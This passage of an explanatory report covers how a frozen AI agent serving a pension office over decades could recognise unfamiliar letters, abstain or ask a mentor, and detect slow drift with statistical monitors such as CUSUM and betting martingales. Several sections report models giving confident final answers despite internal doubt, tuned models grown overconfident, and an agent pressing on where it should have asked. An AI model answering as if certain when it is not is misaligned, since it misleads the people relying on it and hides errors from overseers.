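Comparing different kinds of text is less reliable still. A broader set of ordinary Classical Chinese prompts had an average perplexity of 229, so the invented history would count as more familiar than ordinary prose if one threshold were used for all text. A prompt asking what outer space is had a perplexity of 29.5, below the average for real events, probably because the two characters for outer space are old words for "great" and "empty". The model answered with traditional cosmology about the great void. The office would need a separate baseline for each kind of letter, and even then an old word with a new meaning could pass as familiar.

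To test the second ability, Chen and colleagues generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt at seven points during training and counted stock phrases of ignorance, such as "not known" and "never heard of". On average, the phrases appeared in 8.3% of continuations for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what an honest speaker would do. They suggest that ministers in the old texts often tell the emperor "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail, and that the model learned this courtesy along with the type of question that prompts it. On a small set of prompts tracked through training, the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones grew from 1.21 to 1.50, while phrases of ignorance showed no upward trend.

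They also tested four sizes of GPT-2, an English model, and three sizes of a Japanese one. Of the eight models, counting their own, all but the two smallest Japanese ones had higher perplexity on invented history. None of the eight produced significantly more phrases expressing ignorance on unfamiliar questions. The largest GPT-2 completed a sentence about the population of Mars with 6.6 billion people.

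The models were small, with at most 1.56 billion weights, and none had been trained to answer questions. Counting keywords misses doubt expressed in other terms and counts politeness as doubt. The seven checkpoints come from a single training run, so they are not independent, and Chen and colleagues call the reversed pattern suggestive. They conclude that a model needs explicit training to express ignorance. The experiment partly supports this, since the models did not express ignorance without such training, but it did not include a model that had received it. Larger vintage models, in English and Chinese and with audited cut-off dates, would allow a stronger test.

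### Questions that tuned models should not answer

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good replies, then on people's preferences between replies, and more recently with rewards for answers that a program can check.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models abstain, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some of the questions have no known answer or depend on opinion. Others rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary fact or leave the asker's intention unclear. The rest concern recent events, on which the training data may be out of date. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Expressing doubt, asking for clarification and correcting the premise all count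 as abstaining. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, tuned | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tuned | 78% | 66% |
| The same model with reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
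| Qwen 2.5 32B, tuned | 75% | 71% |
| The same model with reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

The Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstained about equally often, so the larger model was not noticeably better at recognising when to stop. Training a model to reason at length before answering made it more accurate but lowered recall by 20 points in one case and 28 in the other. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. The gap that Chen and colleagues found in small base models therefore also exists in post-trained models.

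The averages combine very different results for different kinds of question. Recall was close to 100% on one set of questions that nobody can answer and close to zero on medical cases with missing details. A pension claim that leaves out a relevant fact is more like the medical cases. The more accurate models abstained less on questions whose answers had changed since training, and the share of such questions can only grow for a model that is not updated.

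Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark, found the same two patterns in newer ones. It tested six leading models that accept images, using 6,069 pairs of a picture and an instruction for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction referred to something that was not in the picture, but 2.6% of the time when it could have referred to more than one thing in the picture. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, model size made little difference to the abstention rate, and more reasoning lowered it.

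Before it freezes its model, an office could run a similar test by inventing a dozen treaties, writing claims under them and counting how many the agent processes. *PhantomBench* (2026) presents evidence that a model's behaviour on made-up concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones.

### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

A model that earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else should always guess rather than admit ignorance, because only a guess can earn the point. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, add a safe fallback, such as "I don't know", that earns c points, where c is between 0 and 1. A model that maximises its average reward should then answer only when its chance of being right is above c. This is Chow's rule again, and with the pension office's figures c would be 0.99.

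The standard training method often fails with this reward. Arora and colleagues show this with a small network that could either try to solve a maze or walk to a safe square nearby. With c at 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.3 or more, it always went there and never solved a maze. Early in training most attempts at the maze fail, so going to the safe square earns more on average. Once the network always goes there, it can't learn to solve the maze because it never tries.

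Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × ln(chance of success) + c × ln(1 − chance of error)

Suppose c is 0.8, and the model solves a problem 1% of the time and falls back the other 99%. If it learns to solve the problem 2% of the time, its average reward increases by 0.002, which gives it almost no incentive to improve. The new quantity increases by 0.14, about 70 times as much, because a logarithm is steep near zero.

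Maximizing the new quantity makes the model less cautious than Chow's rule does, though. Suppose the model's answer to a certain letter is right half the time, whatever it does. With c at 0.8, the model would ask every time under Chow's rule, but the formula above is highest when it answers 40% of the time and asks the rest. The difference matters less for letters the model almost never answers correctly. Training uses a limited number of sampled attempts, and if none succeeds, the first term has no effect, so the model learns to ask.

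Arora and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME, an American school competition. At its least cautious setting, the model got 79.1% of the problems wrong, so it solved at most 20.9%. At its most cautious setting, with c at 0.8, it got 8.9% wrong and solved 3.1 percentage points fewer, or at most 17.8%. This is a large improvement, but at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, whereas a model that answered only if it was at least 80% sure would have got at most a fifth wrong.

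In the game Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, rewarding a safe stop made the model win more often. With c at 0.5, it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6%, while a model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17%. Most of the second model's mine hits came late in the game, when a safe move that no longer led to a win earned nothing. An agent with a deadline and no reward for stopping has the same incentive to gamble.

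In this method, each training problem ended with a sentence that set the level of caution, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". An office could therefore raise the model's caution through the prompt as the decades pass, without changing the weights. But the model learned only five levels, and the highest was 0.8.

### Whether the habit carries over

A model trained in 2026 to admit ignorance will have learned to do so on questions from 2026. Arora and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and then tested it on *AbstentionBench*, which includes questions about history, medicine and geography. They report F1, which combines how often the model abstained when it should have with how often its abstentions were appropriate. The model scored 0.472 at a low level of caution and 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary tuned model of the same size. Chen and colleagues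 cite Lin, Hilton and Evans, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence and found that these statements remained moderately accurate when the questions changed.

However, Kirichenko and colleagues found a limit when they traced one family of models, Tülu 3, through each stage of post-training. The early stages generally raised abstention but lowered it on questions with missing facts, possibly because the training examples included few such questions. So the habit of abstaining may carry over to new subjects but still fail when the reason for not knowing is new. Arora and colleagues claim only "hints of generalization" and leave tasks unlike those in training, and long tasks for agents, to future work.

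An agent that asks a mentor for help needs to say what it is missing as well as admit that it doesn't know. The literature review in *EARS* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, describes a benchmark on which models struggled to identify the cause of their own uncertainty. It also describes Abstain-R1, a method that rewards a model both for abstaining and for asking a useful follow-up question.

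### Reading the signal from outside

Post-training can damage a model's internal signal of uncertainty even while teaching it to express uncertainty in words. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of five model families on questions about obscure facts. The base models rarely assigned a probability of 95% or more to a wrong answer, and the tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors. Under Chow's rule these are the most harmful errors, because the agent never asks about them. The excess confidence appeared only in the last layers. In the early and middle layers, the wrong answers had almost no lead.

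That suggests two precautions for the office that don't rely on the agent to report its own doubt, though researchers have tested neither over long periods. The office could keep the base model alongside the tuned one and use its perplexity to score letters. It could also train a small separate program to read the tuned model's middle layers and decide when to refer a letter. *EARS* describes a system of this kind, LatentRefusal, which detects unanswerable database queries from a model's middle layers.

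Instructing a model to abstain when unsure helps, but the wording matters. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt listing the situations in which to abstain made models abstain more often when they should, without causing many needless abstentions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which models were told to answer a multiple-choice question only if their confidence was above a stated percentage. At a threshold of 100%, a model should never answer, but Google's Gemma 3 27B still answered at least a fifth of the questions under 7 of the 20 wordings tested.

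### What year the model takes it to be

Language models tend to assume that the present is close to the end of their training data, as Gemini 3 did when it refused to accept that the year was 2025. A model that recognised how much time had passed since its training could treat all its knowledge with more suspicion.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. The direct way is to ask the model what year it is. The indirect way is to have it continue a phrase such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past, and the first year for which "is" or "will" becomes more likely marks its implied present. In 13 base models, the implied present was on average about 10 months from the end of the training data.

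They then tried to move both dates by stating a different year in the prompt, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small model that had learned to expect a date in its prompt gave the stated year 94.6% of the time when asked directly. Its verb tenses matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time, and its implied present always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Larger models did better, but even the best of them, with 27 billion weights, matched its tenses to the stated year in only 53.3% of cases, though it always gave the right year when asked. Further training on text with shifted dates did not move the tenses reliably either. Editing the weights moved the date that the edit targeted but left the other almost unchanged.

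So an agent in 2126 with the date in its prompt will probably state the date correctly but may still write about 2060 as the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only short phrases, so their results do not show whether this mistake leads to wrong decisions. A cautious office would not rely on the model to reason about dates, since ordinary software can work out a claimant's age and which version of the law applied on a given day, and put the results in the prompt.

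### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Benchmarks use questions designed to be unanswerable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary work. It used 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic sells, to compare how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

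The agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by collecting test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), requesting passwords or access (12%) and seeking approval (11%). An unfamiliar situation is not among the listed reasons. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that the agent often went ahead when it should have asked.

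Anthropic qualifies these figures, noting that Claude itself classified the reasons, that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that a planning feature of the product may affect how often it asks. Nearly all the work was programming, where users usually notice a mistake soon. The company says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. But an ambiguous task is easier to recognise than an unfamiliar one. The treaty claim is clear, so an agent trained to ask about vague requests would have no reason to ask about it.

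The study also found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and in over 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A pension agent's mentors would similarly come to trust it, and the agent would then have to raise more of the questions itself.

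An agent that asks for help can also weaken the judgement of the person it asks. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people had access to AI advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In one experiment, the share who declined to answer fell from 44% to 3%. If the pension agent attaches a draft reply to each question, a mentor who would otherwise have said they didn't know may approve the draft. The office could have mentors record their own answer before they see the agent's.

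## Detecting change too slow to notice step by step

During a slow drift, few letters stand out on their own at first. To see the change early, the office has to compare many letters at once, and what it finds depends mostly on which letters it compares.

### One feature that moves 0.01 a year

Suppose the office measures one feature of each letter, such as how formal the wording is, on a scale where letters have a standard deviation of 1. The average moves by 0.01 a year, always in the same direction. The office compares the averages of two samples of equal size. It accepts a false alarm in 5% of tests when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants to detect a real difference in 80% of tests (80% power). If the true averages differ by δ, each sample needs about

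n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 15.68 / δ²

letters, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the distances along the standard bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%.

| Comparison | Difference δ | Letters needed per sample |
|---|---|---|
| One day with the day before | 0.01 / 365 | about 21 billion |
| One year with the year before | 0.01 | about 156,800 |
| Year 100 with the stored original | 1 | 16 |

Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a hundred times as much drift requires one ten-thousandth as many letters. If an office receives 10,000 letters a year and compares each year's letters with the previous year's, each comparison has about an 11% chance of a significant result, versus 5% if nothing were changing. If it instead compares each year's letters with 10,000 stored at the start, the chance passes 80% in year 4.

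Comparing each year with the year four years earlier would work equally well in year 4. But that comparison gives a difference of 0.04 in year 10 and again in year 300, so the office would learn that its letters are changing without learning how far they have moved from the original. It could calculate the total change by recording every yearly difference and adding them up. An office that records only "no significant change" each year cannot do this.

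The choice of reference also matters when the agent judges letters one at a time. The office sets its threshold to flag the top 5% of letters in the reference, and the table below shows the share of new letters it flags.

| Year | Compared with the original letters | Compared with all letters so far | Compared with last year's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 26% | 11% | 5.1% |
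| 200 | 64% | 18% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 91% | 25% | 5.1% |

If the office compares each year's letters with the previous year's, it flags the same share every year, and that share is almost exactly what it would flag without drift.

### Many features, and drift that turns back

The example assumes that the office knows which feature to watch. If it has 1,000 features and only one drifts, it can test each at 0.005% significance to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. It then needs only about 48 letters per sample in year 100, up from 16. Merging all the features into one distance works much worse, because ordinary variation in the others hides the one that drifts, as in the earlier example with 512 features.

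Testing features separately can miss a change in how they vary together, because each feature may look the same alone. For example, letters from abroad might shift from coming mainly from the oldest pensioners to coming mainly from the youngest, while the number of foreign letters and the spread of ages stay the same. Hinder and colleagues tested this on artificial streams of 750 data points. When only the relationship between two features drifted, a test that took one feature at a time did little better than chance. That test also got worse quickly as they added features that did not drift, since some features look changed by accident.

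One method in their survey does not require choosing a feature in advance. The office labels its stored letters "old" and its recent ones "new", and trains a separate classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier beats guessing on letters it has not seen, the two samples differ. The choice of classifier matters, because a simple linear one did well when the whole distribution shifted in one direction but was no better than chance on the changed combinations.

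The example also assumes that the drift keeps its direction. If the average moved up or down by 0.01 at random each year, it would typically be only 0.1 from the start after a century, and the office would need about 1,570 letters per sample to detect the change. If the average rose for a hundred years and then fell back over the next hundred, comparing year 200 with the original would show no change. That result is correct for year 200, when the letters again resemble the fixed model's training data, but the comparison would miss the drift in between, when the agent may have made more mistakes.

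Averaging can also hide a change that later reverses. Hinder and colleagues describe a data stream that goes from state A to state B and back to A. If the office splits the record in the middle of B, both halves contain the same mixture and look identical. They recommend methods that examine the whole record at once and test whether the data depend on the date. In the pension example, a simple version is to plot one letter a year and fit a straight line. At the same significance level and power, the slope would become detectable after about 98 years, with fewer than 100 letters. A straight line would miss a change that later reversed, so the office would need a more flexible test to detect one.

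### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference is a sample stored at the start, and a moving reference is a recent sample that the office keeps replacing. Hinder and colleagues also describe growing references, which keep everything since the start, and references held inside a trained model. A frozen language model holds this last kind of reference, since its surprisal compares every letter with the text it learned from. Hinder and colleagues warn that such a reference can miss changes, because a model's errors or scores are only loosely related to changes in the data.

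In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used both fixed and moving references in tests for Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. On public test streams, they compared each stretch of data with the one just before it. On a table of about 137.5 million rows that feeds the company's recommendations, they compared each portion with a single sample from before the drift, which also took much less computing. They added the drift to this table themselves, so they knew its size in each portion.

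With strong drift, the most consistent test had a detection rate of 80.4% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Its score also correlated closely with the size of the drift (0.94), which is the main benefit of a fixed reference. With weak drift, which flipped at most 0.57% of the target values, neither this test nor its nearest rival was reliable. A third test, which examined each column separately, raised an alarm everywhere because some columns worked like identification numbers. A pension office would make the same mistake if it left dates and case numbers in the letters it compares.

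Pullu and colleagues used the two kinds of reference on different data, so their results do not show which is better. The choice depends on what the operator will do after an alarm. A company that retrains its model on recent data can reasonably use those data as the new reference, because the model has learned from them. A fixed model does not learn from new data, so its main reference should remain its training data, however old they become. The office can also use a moving reference to detect sudden events. In year 300, when the fixed reference flags 91% of letters, a new treaty that doubles foreign claims in a month would be easier to detect by comparison with last year's letters.

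### How an agent's memory moves the reference

An agent with frozen weights can still have a moving reference if it updates its notes. Suppose the notes include an estimate of how formal a normal letter is, and each year the agent moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that year's average. The gap between the average and the estimate grows until the yearly correction equals the yearly drift. This happens at a gap of 0.10, and the agent then flags about 6% of letters in both year 50 and year 300.

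Stored cases can produce the same effect. Suppose the agent treats a letter as familiar if it lies within 1 unit of a stored case, and stores every letter it answers. It answers and stores a letter 0.9 units from the nearest case, then a later letter 0.9 units beyond that one. After a hundred such steps, the agent accepts letters 90 units away from anything a mentor has seen. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm avoids this because it stores only the mentor's answers.

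Recalibration has a similar side effect. Giving recent letters more weight, as Barber and colleagues do, helps conformal prediction maintain its target error rate. But the cut-off then moves with the letters, so the office cannot use it to measure how far they have drifted. Surprisal can also shift, because a language model gives a phrase a higher probability when similar phrases appear earlier in its prompt. If the office adds recent letters to the prompt as examples, new usage will have lower surprisal even though the model's weights have not changed.

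The office can prevent this by also scoring every letter with the prompt it used in the first year, and by keeping the original sample where the agent cannot edit it. It should store the letters as well as their scores, since later staff may want to test a feature that nobody considered at first.

### Adding up small deviations

Comparing year 100 with the start ignores the 99 years in between. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses every reading as it arrives. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, give the rule for a running total M that starts at zero:

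M_t = max(0, M_{t−1} + x_t − ν)

x_t is the latest reading, and ν is an allowance for deviations too small to matter. When the total passes a level θ, the office raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. The rule is used to track a model's errors, but it works for any series of numbers. In this example, the office measures one letter each year, and x_t is how far that letter's formality lies above the original average.

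Suppose the allowance is 0.25, the alarm level is 5 and there is no noise. The reading in year t is then 0.01 × t, so the total stays at zero for 25 years. It rises by 0.01 in year 26, 0.02 in year 27 and so on, reaching 0.01 × m(m + 1)/2 after m years of increases. This first passes 5 when m is 32, so the alarm comes in year 57, when the average has moved by 0.57. If the office measured each letter against the previous year's average, every reading would be 0.01, below the allowance, and the total would never rise.

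Real letters vary, so the alarm may come earlier or later, and it can also come when nothing has changed. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of readings between false alarms as

(e^(2νb) − 2νb − 1) / (2ν²), where b = θ + 1.166.

With b = 6.166 and 2νb = 3.083, the average gap between false alarms is (21.8 − 3.083 − 1) / 0.125, or about 142 readings. An office with no drift would therefore have roughly a 30% chance of an alarm by year 57, so an alarm in that year is weak evidence of drift. Raising the alarm level to 10 lengthens the average gap to about 2,070 years, but it delays the noise-free alarm only to year 70, because the drift keeps growing relative to the noise.

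Averaging all 10,000 letters each year speeds up detection. The yearly average has a standard deviation of 0.01. In units of that standard deviation, the drift raises the average by 1 each year, and without noise the total passes 5 in year 3. But this assumes that the office knows the original average exactly. If it estimated that average from 10,000 stored letters, the estimate is typically off by 0.01. An estimate 0.01 too low makes every later year look one unit too high, and the total passes 5 in year 7 even with no drift. A stored sample of a million letters would bring the typical error well below the allowance.

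The rule above detects only increases. An office that does not know the direction of the drift needs a second total for decreases, which roughly doubles the rate of false alarms.

### False alarms over a long life

A daily test at 1% significance gives about 365 false alarms in a century in which nothing changes, and the chance of at least one reaches 50% after 69 days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap for anyone monitoring a deployed model, because an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is stable.

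False alarms do more than waste time. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that frequent ones annoy the experts who have to check them, so the monitor loses credibility. A mentor who has investigated 300 false alarms may not look closely at the next alarm, even if it is real.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in a century below 5%, the office could divide that 5% among the days, testing each at a significance level of about 0.00014%. But it must choose the period in advance, and the guarantee ends with that period. CUSUM needs no end date, but it limits only how often false alarms occur on average, so one will eventually occur.

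### Betting that something has changed

A test martingale caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without an end date. It works like a gambler who bets that the letters have changed:

1. The gambler starts with 1 unit of imaginary money.
2. Before each letter arrives, she bets on where it will rank among the stored letters. If nothing has changed, the bet must not be in her favour, so that it multiplies her money by at most 1 on average.
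3. The office multiplies her money by the result.
4. If her money ever reaches 20, the office raises an alarm.

Let p be the share of stored letters that score below the new one. If nothing has changed and the stored sample is very large, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet of size η multiplies the money by 1 + η(p − ½). With η = 1, a letter that scores above 80% of the stored letters multiplies the money by 1.3, and one that scores above only 20% multiplies it by 0.7. As long as nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1. If the letters have drifted by one standard deviation, p averages 0.76 and the money reaches 20 after about 15 letters.

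The cap follows from the fairness of the bets. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as she has 20 units. Fair bets cannot raise her expected money, so it is at most 1 when she stops. If she reached 20 more than 5% of the time, her expected money would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however many letters arrive. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939, and for a cap of α the alarm level is 1/α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the same cap for a version that ranks each letter among all the earlier ones, if the letters are exchangeable, which conformal prediction also requires.

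### Monitors built on bets

When each letter is ranked among all the earlier ones, letters that arrive after a change join the reference and make later letters of the new kind look normal. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. A growing reference that starts at deployment also cannot detect a change that happened before then. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives an example in which a harmful shift was present from the beginning and the gambler's money did not grow. An agent that starts work several years after its training faces the same problem, so its reference should come from the training data and not from its first year of letters.

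Shaer and colleagues use a fixed stored sample instead. Such a sample never matches the true distribution perfectly, and a gambler could get rich by betting on the mismatch. They therefore charge her a tax on every bet, as large as the likely error in the stored sample. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, give a simple formula for this tax per unit bet, leaving out a scale factor:

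ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of stored letters and δ is the chance that the real error is larger. If the office sets δ at 5%, the tax is 0.043 for 1,000 letters and 0.014 for 10,000. In the pension example the average p rises by only 0.0028 a year. The gambler therefore cannot expect to profit until about year 15 with 1,000 stored letters, or year 5 with 10,000. In the second case, good bets on all 10,000 letters a year would bring her to 20 at around year 8. The cap is also looser than it looks, because the stored sample may be worse than the tax allows for. With both percentages at 5%, the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

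A long quiet period causes another delay. The gambler pays tax on every bet she places while nothing changes, and after the change she must first win that money back. Liu and colleagues replace her with a series of gamblers, one for each letter, who each keep their share of the money in cash until their letter arrives. The shares add up to 1, so the cap still holds. Later gamblers get smaller shares, and after a million letters, which is a century of post, the next one starts with about four billionths of a unit. But money grows exponentially after a clear change, and at the growth rate in the example above she would need a little over 100 letters to reach 20 units, instead of 15 letters. Liu and colleagues prove that any monitor with a lifetime cap must have some delay of this kind, which grows with the logarithm of the quiet period.

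In their experiments, this helped with sudden changes. On artificial data with a sudden shift of one standard deviation, the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' monitor rose from 24 observations when the shift came immediately to 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. The new monitor's delay rose by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the period before the shift became about 2.7 times as long. In a test with photographs, corrupted images followed 8,000 clean ones. With 1,000 stored images, the new monitor raised an alarm after 51 corrupted images and the older one after 245.

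*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) removes the tax by calculating exactly how ranks behave when the office reuses one stored sample. Three stored letters, put in order, leave four slots for a new one: below all three, above all three, and two in between. The first new letter has a 1 in 4 chance of landing in each slot. If it lands in the top slot, the next letter has a 2 in 5 chance of landing there too, because the stored letters may have missed the upper end of the range. The gambler has to beat these updated odds. With 20 stored images, Kuang and Xia's monitor reached an 80% detection rate after 28 corrupted images, while Shaer and colleagues' monitor did not reach it within 5,000.

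However, the updated odds weaken the monitor against slow drift. They combine the stored sample with every letter since, so the reference in effect grows. After a year of 10,000 new letters, 1,000 stored letters make up only about a tenth of it. This is an inference from Kuang and Xia's formula, because their own tests of gradual drift lasted only 100 observations.

They also prove a limit for every monitor that caps false alarms without assumptions about the distribution of the letters. Suppose the letters have already shifted by μ standard deviations when monitoring starts. With n stored letters and a 5% cap, the chance of ever detecting the shift is at most

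Φ(√n × μ − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For 10,000 stored letters and a shift of 0.01, the limit is 26%, even if the office watches for a thousand years, because new letters provide no further information about the old ones. With 100,000 stored letters it rises to 94%. The office can collect a large sample cheaply before deployment, but it may be unable to do so later.

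A bet on the average rank can miss a change. If half the letters become more formal and the other half become less formal, the average rank stays at one half. Kuang and Xia simulated three changes of this kind, and after 1,000 observations the monitors that bet on the average had almost never detected them. Monitors that bet on whether letters fall in the middle or at the edges of the stored range nearly always did. The office can split the gambler's money between the two bets, and the cap still holds.

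The experiments are a weak guide to slow drift. Both teams simulated gradual change at 0.015 to 0.05 standard deviations per observation. In the pension example, the average moves by 0.01 over 10,000 letters, at least 15,000 times slower. Liu and colleagues also note that their theory assumes a change to one new, stable distribution and does not directly cover gradual change.

Other monitors relax the lifetime cap or the need to choose a feature. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) lets the gambler learn from the stream which kind of change to bet on. The bets use either numerical representations of the text or concepts that a language model proposes. On three real data sets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these monitors detected changes faster than ones with a fixed bet. As few as 30 stored examples were enough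 to control false alarms effectively. But the method controls the average time between false alarms, as CUSUM does, so an office that runs it for centuries should expect some.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) aim for a monitor that ignores harmless changes. Their example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If its patients become somewhat younger, the monitor reweights its old records to match the new mix, as conformal prediction can, and raises no alarm. If they become much older than any patient in the records, reweighting fails and the monitor raises an alarm. The framework allows the records either to stay fixed or to take in new cases. If they take in new cases, patients who are a little older each year gradually become part of the monitor's baseline, so it may miss slow drift. The monitor can also detect when patients of the same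 age start to face a different risk, but only if it receives data on who fell ill.

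## Changes that the inputs do not show

The tests above compare letters with other letters, so they cannot detect a rule change, such as a higher pension age, until people start to write differently.

### Two offices with the same post

Suppose two countries use copies of the same fixed model to answer letters to their pension offices. People in both countries write the same letters in the same proportions, and the agent gets 5% of its answers wrong. About 2% of the letters come from people aged 65 or 66 who want to claim, and the agent correctly tells them that they may. Then the second country raises its pension age to 67, but for now its people write the same letters as before. The agent still tells people aged 65 and 66 that they may claim, so its error rate there rises to 7%.

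Any monitor that reads only the letters will raise an alarm equally often in both offices, however good the detector or long the record, because it receives the same data in both countries. The same is true if it also reads the agent's answers, confidence and internal features, since a model with fixed weights computes all of these from the letter. If the monitor has an 80% chance of detecting the reform, it also has an 80% chance of a false alarm in the country that changed nothing.

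In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), Sanderink proves a version of this for monitors that pool a model's estimates of its own likely errors. In a test with 10,000 small photographs, such a monitor detected blur and other corruption with an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the right answers changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. Two other experiments had similar results. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a pure rule change moved none of the measures that work without right answers, in either of two fields. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), Solozobov added artificial drift to about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection data set. His monitor caught every input shift, with or without a rule change, but never a rule change alone.

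Most real reforms eventually change the letters the office receives, for example when 66-year-olds write to ask why the newspaper gives the age as 67. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this mixture drift, and it is the only kind of rule change that a monitor can detect without being given the right answers. Even then, the monitor can detect only that the letters have changed, not which answers have become wrong. The office can also add the new law to the agent's documents, which changes its inputs directly.

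A change that nobody announces is harder to handle. Suppose an infection slowly becomes resistant to a drug. Patients arrive with the same symptoms and test results as before, but a treatment that used to cure 90% of them now cures 70%.

Three kinds of information can reveal a change like these:

- Outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or an auditor's finding that the office paid someone too early.
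- Corrections, such as appeals. These arrive mostly for errors that hurt the person who wrote. After the pension age rises, the agent pays people who are not yet entitled, and few of them will complain. If the age had fallen, the agent would have refused people wrongly, and appeals would soon follow.
- Fresh decisions, in which people decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

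All three cost time or money, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs, which come without their right answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this always requires an assumption about how the world has changed. Even complete knowledge of the old cases, their right answers and the new cases is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases, unless the assumption also determines the right answers to them.

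Suppose a clinic's program diagnoses flu in everyone who has a fever. In past winters half the patients had flu, and 90% of those with flu had a fever, compared with 20% of the others. So 55% of patients had a fever, and the program was wrong about 15% of patients. This winter 76% have a fever. The program's new error rate depends on the reason:

- If flu is more common but has the same symptoms, 80% of patients have it, and the error rate falls to 12%.
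- If a patient with a fever is exactly as likely to have flu as before, and so is a patient without one, the error rate rises to about 16.5%.
- If the extra fevers come from a new disease that always causes fever, the error rate is about 55%.

The clinic sees the same fevers in all three cases. Garg and colleagues show that no single method can be right under both of the first two assumptions, which researchers call label shift and covariate shift.

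Their own method, average thresholded confidence, estimates the error rate by counting low-confidence cases. Suppose the agent got 50 of 1,000 past letters wrong. The office finds the confidence level that 50 of the 1,000 letters fall below, say 0.70. Only the number has to match, so these need not be the letters the agent got wrong. If 90 of next year's 1,000 letters fall below 0.70, the office estimates an error rate of 9%. Across a wide range of data sets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

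Other methods average the model's confidence, or reweight old errors to match the new mix of cases. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models. Sethi and Kantardzic count the cases in the region where the classifier is unsure. Each method needs something to stay true:

| Method | Sign of a higher error rate | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|
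| Average confidence | Confidence falls | Confidence still matches the chance of being right |
| Thresholded confidence | More letters fall below the old cut-off | The number below the cut-off still matches the number of errors |
| Reweighting | Kinds of letter with many past errors become more common | Each letter has the same right answer as before, and the old sample includes every kind |
| Disagreement | Models disagree more often | Harmful changes make the models disagree |
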